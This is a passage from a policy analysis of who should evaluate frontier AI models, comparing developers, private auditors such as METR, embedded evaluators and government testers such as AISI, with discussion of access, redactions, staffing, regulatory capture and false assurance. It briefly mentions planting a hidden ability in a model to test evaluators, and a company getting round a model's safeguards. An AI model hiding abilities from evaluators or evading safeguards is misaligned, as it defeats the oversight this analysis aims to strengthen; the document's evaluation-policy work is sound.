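### Who controls publication?

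Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation now "relies on the goodwill" of a few companies. Developers decide which evaluators to invite, what to show them and how long to give them. Apollo Research, for example, had access to GPT-6 Astra for only three days. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators.

Its source for that warning is a Reuters investigation, which The Indian Express also published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry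 trade secrets to rivals.

The investigation supports the warning, with some qualifications. The two people were anonymous. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced terms for METR that include no veto. In November, Kalkar and colleagues called Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague, though the same announcement specifies what METR's staff can't see. Reuters also quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper, as an expert, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

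The same article contains stronger evidence from the evaluators. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack. The work took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also say that some of their drafting and redaction decisions took into account the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

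METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. A common fund would not have removed this pressure, which came from METR's need for access, and only a legal right of access would do so.

Even an evaluator who is free to publish a conclusion may not be able to show why it is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up, which would make the risks worse. Those are serious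 reasons, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Government testers depend on developers' goodwill too. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. A law could give private evaluators the same right of access to models as officials. Dependence on goodwill is therefore a reason to legislate, but it doesn't settle who should do the testing.

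### Who judges the auditors?

Supporters of state testing reply that somebody has to decide which auditors are good enough. Leicht concedes this. He worries that evaluators who are friendly with a lab's staff will become reluctant to confront them, and concludes that the government will need some capacity of its own to oversee the evaluators. He expects overseeing evaluators to be easier than overseeing the training of frontier models.

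Kalkar and colleagues propose a body that would license private evaluators and inspect their work but never test models itself, because they think doing both would create a conflict of interest. It would examine a random selection of evaluations, those with the highest stakes, and those that drew credible complaints. It wouldn't have to be part of the government. If someone disputed a finding, a second private evaluator could review it.

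A second evaluator would catch many ordinary mistakes, but fewer if it thought like the first, and Kalkar and colleagues give good reasons to expect that it would. They note that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the developers' own staff, and they cite a warning that it could become an ideological "monoculture". If the two evaluators disagreed, the licensing body would also have to decide which was right, and people who had never run a test might find that hard. Tech Policy Press adds that enforcement means little if the only people who can audit AI systems work for the regulated companies.

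If private evaluators did all the testing and the government repeated a tenth of it to check their work, the government would need roughly 7 to 60 full-time staff. Stein and colleagues collected rough estimates that testing 12 models a year would take 40 to 400 people, and judging the results would take 3 to 20. Repeating a tenth of the tests would therefore take 4 to 40 people, in addition to those judging the results.

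A tenth may or may not be enough. Four kinds of test on 12 models make 48 tests, so officials would repeat about five a year. Suppose that a single evaluator does all the testing, that 30% of its tests are badly inadequate, and that a repeat exposes an inadequate test 80% of the time. Each repeat then has a 24% chance of exposing one, and five repeats have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.24)⁵ ≈ 75%.

Now suppose that five evaluators share the work and only one is that careless. If officials repeat one test from each evaluator a year, they have only a 24% chance of catching the careless one that year. More evaluators make a government less dependent on METR but spread random checks more thinly. Officials would have to choose some of the tests to repeat based on suspicion, and they would need enough experience to know what looks suspicious.

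Proficiency tests are cheaper. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea from forensic science, where laboratories receive samples whose correct results are already known, sometimes without being told they are being tested. For AI, a small government team could train a freely available model to hide an ability, give the model to every licensed evaluator and count how many found the ability. This would give at least a rough estimate of how often each evaluator misses a dangerous ability, though an evaluator who can find a planted ability may still miss one that arose by accident. The team would need people who could build such a model and judge how realistic it was.

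Some checking doesn't require any access to a model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up in one measure of Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR did the analysis. A statistician with the unredacted data could repeat those calculations, much as reviewers at the American drug regulator do with clinical trial data. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see full reports in some circumstances, as would Kalkar and colleagues. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a regulator would need someone able to choose between them.

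A few dozen people could probably do all of this, including the few secret tests that government staff must help design. Repeating tests would also keep them in practice. This is a much smaller staff than a laboratory that tests every model would need, but a larger one than a licensing office would need.

### Four arrangements compared

The ratings below describe how things stood in late 2026 and are matters of judgement.

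| | Developer | Private auditor | Embedded evaluator | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low. It profits from a good result. | Medium. It needs the developer's consent and sometimes its money. | Medium. It needs the developer's consent and works beside its staff. | Fairly high. It doesn't need the developer's business, but politicians can lean on it. |
| Access | Full. It owns the model and the records. | Low to medium. It often gets a finished model for a few days. | High. It can see internal systems and interview staff, with some exceptions. | Medium. It often gets unprotected models, but rarely sees inside the company. |
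| Skill | High. It knows its own model best, though it can miss its own mistakes. | High in a few organisations. The pool of experts is small. | High. It draws on the same small pool. | Uneven. AISI is strong, but the EU has struggled to hire. |
| Speed | High. It can test during training. | Medium. It has to wait for access. | High once it has agreed terms. It is there when something goes wrong. | Medium. It can test quickly but hires slowly. |
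| Accountability | Low. It answers mainly to its owners. | Low to medium. It answers to its clients or donors and has a reputation to protect. | Low to medium. It can publish, but the company can redact its evidence. | Medium to high. It answers to ministers and legislators, though much of its work is secret. |

Among the three outsiders, the embedded evaluator rates best on access, and the government tester rates best on independence and accountability. A law could improve several of the ratings for private evaluators by giving them a right of access and barring companies from choosing their own evaluators. It would be harder for a law to enlarge the pool of experts, which governments also recruit from.

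A government could combine the columns by embedding its own staff in AI developers. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, but the examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks are employed by the regulator. Charnock and colleagues also point to on-site inspection in nuclear power and meat production, where American inspectors are normally officials too. Putting six people in each of five developers would take only 30 staff. Leicht's two objections are a bigger obstacle than the number of people. He argues that developers' staff would stop talking, and that officials shouldn't be there because it would be too intrusive. Bank supervision is some evidence against the second objection, at least in industries where a failure would harm the public. It is harder to know whether AI researchers would talk to officials, because nobody seems to have tried it on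 this scale.

### Mixed systems

The two sides' proposals are closer than their slogans. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Leicht would let the government decide when to send private evaluators into a company and what to do about their findings. On the other side, Whittlestone and Clark, who argue for public capacity, always assumed that outside researchers would do much of the work.

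American legislators are moving towards such a mixture, and Kalkar and colleagues list their steps so far. California created an official licence for IVOs in September 2026, but no developer has to use an IVO. Connecticut will select up to five IVOs for a pilot scheme, and companies that pass may be able to use the result as evidence in civil cases. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The department's AI testing centre would also develop methods and standards for private testers, which is a good reason for its staff to keep testing models themselves.

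Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. From 2028, large frontier developers there must be audited every year by outside auditors who are "competent" and financially independent of the company. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't specify who decides whether an auditor qualifies.

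## What can make government testing fail?

Illinois could employ its own testers to judge which auditors are competent. Those testers could still fail, however skilled they are. A developer may refuse to give them the model, or give it to them too late. The testers may soften a finding because they need the company's help, or because a minister wants a different answer. Even if they do everything well, people may treat a failure to find problems as proof that a model is safe.

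### How AISI lost access

AISI tests unreleased models with developers' permission, which some developers haven't always given. In 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute couldn't get some developers' models before release, although pre-release tests were meant to be a focus of its work (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In a later report on science diplomacy, the committee warned more generally that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for access to important technology (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*).

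AISI's access became much less certain in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard.

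The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American testers had gone first. Although this was only a request, the companies had good reason to comply, because in June the government had stopped Anthropic from offering its latest models to foreign nationals.

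On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration was again allowing developers to give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. That is also the gap between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

AISI could still have tested the September models after their release, as any customer can. But it would have needed the companies' help to switch off their filters, and any warning would have come after the models were on sale. The episode showed that AISI now needs the goodwill of both the developers and a foreign government.

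### What would a legal right change?

No British regulator can test an AI system before release or prevent its release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The European Commission has more power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

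Article 92 gives the Commission the power to investigate, but not access to every new model a few weeks before release, which AISI usually gets by asking. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any evaluation under the article in its first four months of enforcement. It may not have needed one, because the threat of an evaluation can persuade a developer to answer questions. But a unit of about 36 people couldn't have run many evaluations.

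In November 2026 another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed a British system. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal right to access models or power to halt their deployment. It praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A right of access would not solve the last of these problems, because a company could still release a model that AISI had tested and found dangerous.

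Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Developers of systems that the government designates as high-risk would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.

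AISI wants developers' engineers to tell it which elicitation techniques work, and they will probably speak more freely if AISI stays separate from the regulator, which can fine their employer. Separation only partly protects these conversations, because everyone would know that the regulator acts on AISI's evidence.

For a related problem, an Australian parliamentary committee has also suggested requiring companies to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but stopping regulators from using that information to impose penalties, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. Britain could similarly stop its regulator from basing penalties on engineers' advice to AISI, while letting it use the test results.

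A British law might not have prevented the events of September. Parliament can most easily set conditions for offering a model in Britain, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the committee's chair that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Such conditions wouldn't have applied to it, even though a model can harm people in Britain without being offered there.

The White House's request would have been harder still. A company that received an order from London and the opposite request from Washington could not satisfy both. If Britain provided 4% of its revenue, to use an invented figure, the company would lose that 4% by leaving, whereas an American export order could cut it off from every foreign customer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

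Countries would have more influence if they acted together. The Australian committee thinks developers that train models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of testing institutes, so one institute's evaluation might count in several countries. This would save work and give developers more to lose by refusing. But one bad test would then affect all of those countries, and sharing evaluations wouldn't help if none of the institutes could get the model.

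The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would make independent evaluation of frontier models mandatory, enforced by a new regulator, but this isn't yet law. British ministers have been more cautious. In a September letter, AI minister Kanishka Narayan kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but didn't promise to legislate (Narayan, 2026). The bill that many expected hadn't appeared under either of the last two prime ministers, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

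### Money and deadlines

Testers with a legal right to examine every model still need the staff to do it. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's annual budget at about $10 million. Sexton put it at $15 million in August 2026 and considered that too small for reliable, systematic testing.

On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $156 million, over ten times the larger American figure. AFP doesn't specify a period, but over three years the money would add about $52 million a year, still more than three times the American centre's whole budget.

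If a tester costs $250,000 a year, including computing, the centre can pay for 40 people if its budget is $10 million and 60 if it is $15 million. Estimates collected by Stein and colleagues imply that a full programme of tests needs 40 to 400 staff, so the centre could run one only if the lowest estimates were about right and its staff did little else. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, which would pay for 400.

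Tight staffing matters most when testers have a deadline. A law might give officials 30 days to test each new model before the developer may release it, and a thorough evaluation might take their only team three weeks. If three models arrive on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 21. That leaves nine days for the second, enough for automated tests but not for much elicitation, and none for the third. The government has then properly tested only one of the three models, even though every developer obeyed the law. This scenario is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on 22 September alone.

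Lawmakers could instead make developers wait until the testers have finished. The government would get its tests, but a shortage of staff would delay every release, including those of harmless models. Companies and their customers would soon complain to ministers, whose easiest response would be to shorten the tests, so the testers would be under pressure with this rule too.

A better rule might start the testing period only after the developer has provided everything the testers need, and let the regulator extend it one time if the first tests produce worrying results. Most models would then get a quick check, with slower tests only for the few that looked dangerous. The regulator would still need enough people to do the slower tests, and it can't hire them in the week that a worrying result appears.

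Some of the proposed duties would add a lot of work. The Commons committee wants a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or uses change materially. If 12 models a year each had three such changes, and each change needed a week of automated tests, that would add 36 weeks of testing a year, not counting time to investigate worrying results. Burnham has also asked AISI to prepare international standards for discussion at the G20 and offered its expertise to other countries.

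Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, although their article proposes several new roles for it. They would free up staff time by putting less emphasis on pre-release tests, which would also make the institute less vulnerable if it lost access again. But those tests can reveal a danger before the public gets the model. If AISI runs fewer of them, someone else will have to run them or governments will learn of some dangers later.

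Developers could pay for the testing through fees, as drug companies do for the FDA's reviews. A few large companies could easily afford $100 million a year between them. The law would need to set the fee in advance and require payment whatever the verdict, because testers who depend on a company's money have one more reason to avoid upsetting it.

### Why might testers soften their findings?

Testers who rely on a company's cooperation may begin to protect it, which is one route to regulatory capture. AISI faces the same pressure that METR and Redwood Research felt at OpenAI, though there is no public evidence that it has given in. It has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic. But outsiders can't see any findings it decided not to publish, so they can't be sure it has resisted the pressure.

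When MPs asked about Mythos 5.1, de Zoete passed on Anthropic's explanation and stressed that AISI spoke with the company every day. That account may well be complete and fair, but one would expect the same from a director who wanted access to the next model. As long as access is voluntary, even a careful outsider can't tell whether such an account is candid or meant to protect that access.

A legal right of access would reduce the pressure on a government institute to soften its reports. An institute that thinks a blunt report has a 10% chance of ending its access to a company might decide that one harsh paragraph isn't worth the risk. If the company can't legally end the access, most of that risk disappears. The company could still answer questions slowly and stop volunteering useful advice, which a court would struggle to prevent.

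Capture can also begin outside the testing team. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, the Society for Computers & Law reported. The committee was concerned about a few companies' power over a new market, and didn't claim that testers had changed their results.

In September 2026, the chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, planned to keep that post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He had previously advised the prime minister on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask what safeguards it had put in place. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. It gives only her side and doesn't suggest that he misused any information. ARIA doesn't test models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri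 want AISI to develop research programmes in partnership with it. If that happened while he held both posts, a senior employee of a company that AISI tests would chair AISI's research partner.

The plan for AISI to support Britain's own testing industry could create another conflict. AISI would help British firms become trusted suppliers and help set the requirements for government contracts. It might then find it awkward to report that a firm it had helped ran poor tests. The plan partly avoids this by having a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, certify the firms.

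Keeping a record of edits would be an easy safeguard. When AISI shows a developer a draft, it could log every change the company requests and whether it accepted the change, and let a parliamentary committee read the log. Members would not need technical skill to notice that "severe" had been changed to "notable". Having several independent testers would also help, because an institute that softens a finding risks embarrassment if another tester publishes it in full.

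### Who controls the testers?

Governments can influence their own testers more directly than companies can. The American centre's name changes are weak evidence of what its testers do, and it kept testing after its name no longer included "Safety". But without a statute setting out the centre's duties, an administration can change its purpose as easily as its name.

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier. Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their models from AISI.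 The same officials would therefore have had a say over American testing and whether an allied government could check it.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. That explanation is reasonable, since the centre has lacked influence and AISI has benefited from its closeness to the prime minister. Moving officials closer to power makes it more likely that someone will act on their findings, but it also makes it easier for someone to discourage them from recording an unwelcome one.

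Sexton thinks politics already decides which models Americans can use. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in effect suspended access worldwide. By his account, no systematic evaluation had shown that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals. Another company had found a way round Fable's safeguards and reported it to officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

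Sexton suspects that the administration treated Anthropic more harshly because of its dispute with the Pentagon, and points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order. His evidence for the similarity is an article comparing the two models at programming, which is weak evidence of how dangerous either would be without safeguards. He doesn't show what the government's motive was. Whatever it was, the government published no reason for the order, which is a problem because nobody could check whether the order was fair.

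In Britain, Prime Minister Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter about the growing risks on the day he told MPs about them and called for an international agreement. If he can choose when AISI publishes a warning, he or a successor may also be able to stop it from publishing one. That risk remains even though publicising a warning is useful and AISI may believe everything in this letter.

Relying on private auditors would only partly separate testing from politics. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then restrict the model. Sexton notes that this leaves the final decision open to political influence. Neither that bill nor the related draft Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

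Elected politicians should make some of these decisions, because the decisions involve value judgements about risk. They should make them openly, after the testers have reported. A statute could give the head of the testing body a fixed term, set out the body's duties, and require any minister who overrules its advice to publish a reason. The Fable 5 order might still have gone ahead, but the government would have had to explain why it imposed the ban and why it lifted it.

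### When people trust a pass too much

Testers can prove that a model can carry out an attack by getting it to do so once, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't. AISI accepts that testing can't yet certify safety, and Sexton writes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". But he also wants a process that determines whether models are safe to release, and most people who heard that a model had passed would reasonably assume the government was vouching for it.

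An official pass can do harm if it encourages people to use a model more than the test justifies. Suppose a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and the government keeps those off the market. The rest pass. If the pass leads people to use each of these models *k* times as much in risky settings, and harm rises in proportion, then total harm will be greater than with no test at all when

*k* > 1/(1 − *s*).

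If a test catches 90% of dangerous models, use would have to rise more than tenfold before harm increased. If it catches only 40%, harm would increase once use rose by more than two-thirds. The formula ignores the benefits of extra use, which could be large, but it still suggests that a government should be much more careful about endorsing models when its tests are weak.

Governments want people to trust and adopt AI. The Commons committee argues that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it, and that good safeguards would give small businesses the confidence to adopt it. This aim is legitimate, but it gives governments a reason to present a narrow test result as general reassurance. Passing a test may also protect a developer in court, as it might under Connecticut's pilot scheme, which would weaken one of the developer's incentives to keep looking for faults.

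The committee also lists the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" among its ten gaps. Read literally, closing this gap would require more than AISI thinks testing can provide. The Society for Computers & Law describes the same gap as a lack of mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments. Requiring those assessments is more realistic, because a developer can show what it tested and let others look for flaws in the evidence, even if it can't prove that no danger remains.

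Testers can reduce the risk of false assurance by describing what they tested instead of saying that a model passed. They could report, for example, that two people spent three weeks trying to make a named version of a model attack a simulated network, and that it succeeded in none of 50 attempts. Readers would then know that the test did not cover pathogens or a longer effort. Journalists and salespeople would probably still shorten this to "government finds model safe", so officials would have to correct them, even when the mistake suited a minister.

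### Would the problems go away if officials stopped testing?

Using private evaluators instead would not solve most of these problems. They also need access to models, and METR's experience suggests that they feel at least as much pressure as government testers to stay on good terms with developers. Both problems strengthen the case for a legal right of access, whoever does the testing. Private evaluators would also need time and money. A shortage of either is a reason to fund testing before imposing deadlines, and a government that won't provide the money shouldn't promise the public that it will check every model.

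Political control is a stronger objection to government testing, since a minister can put pressure on a civil servant more easily than on a university. But the Fable 5 order suggests that governments will intervene with or without a systematic evaluation. If officials have good evidence and can publish it, an arbitrary decision is at least harder to defend. The danger is greatest where one office controls the tests, the publication of results and the decision to release a model, so the committee is right to want a regulator separate from AISI.

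The best argument against government testing is that it could give false assurance, because people are likely to trust a government's approval more than a private firm's. But this is an argument against official certificates, and a government can test models without issuing them. It could restrict a model because of bad results and treat good results as limited evidence of safety. To do this, Britain would need a legal power to act on evidence of danger. Neither AISI nor any British regulator has that power before a model is released.
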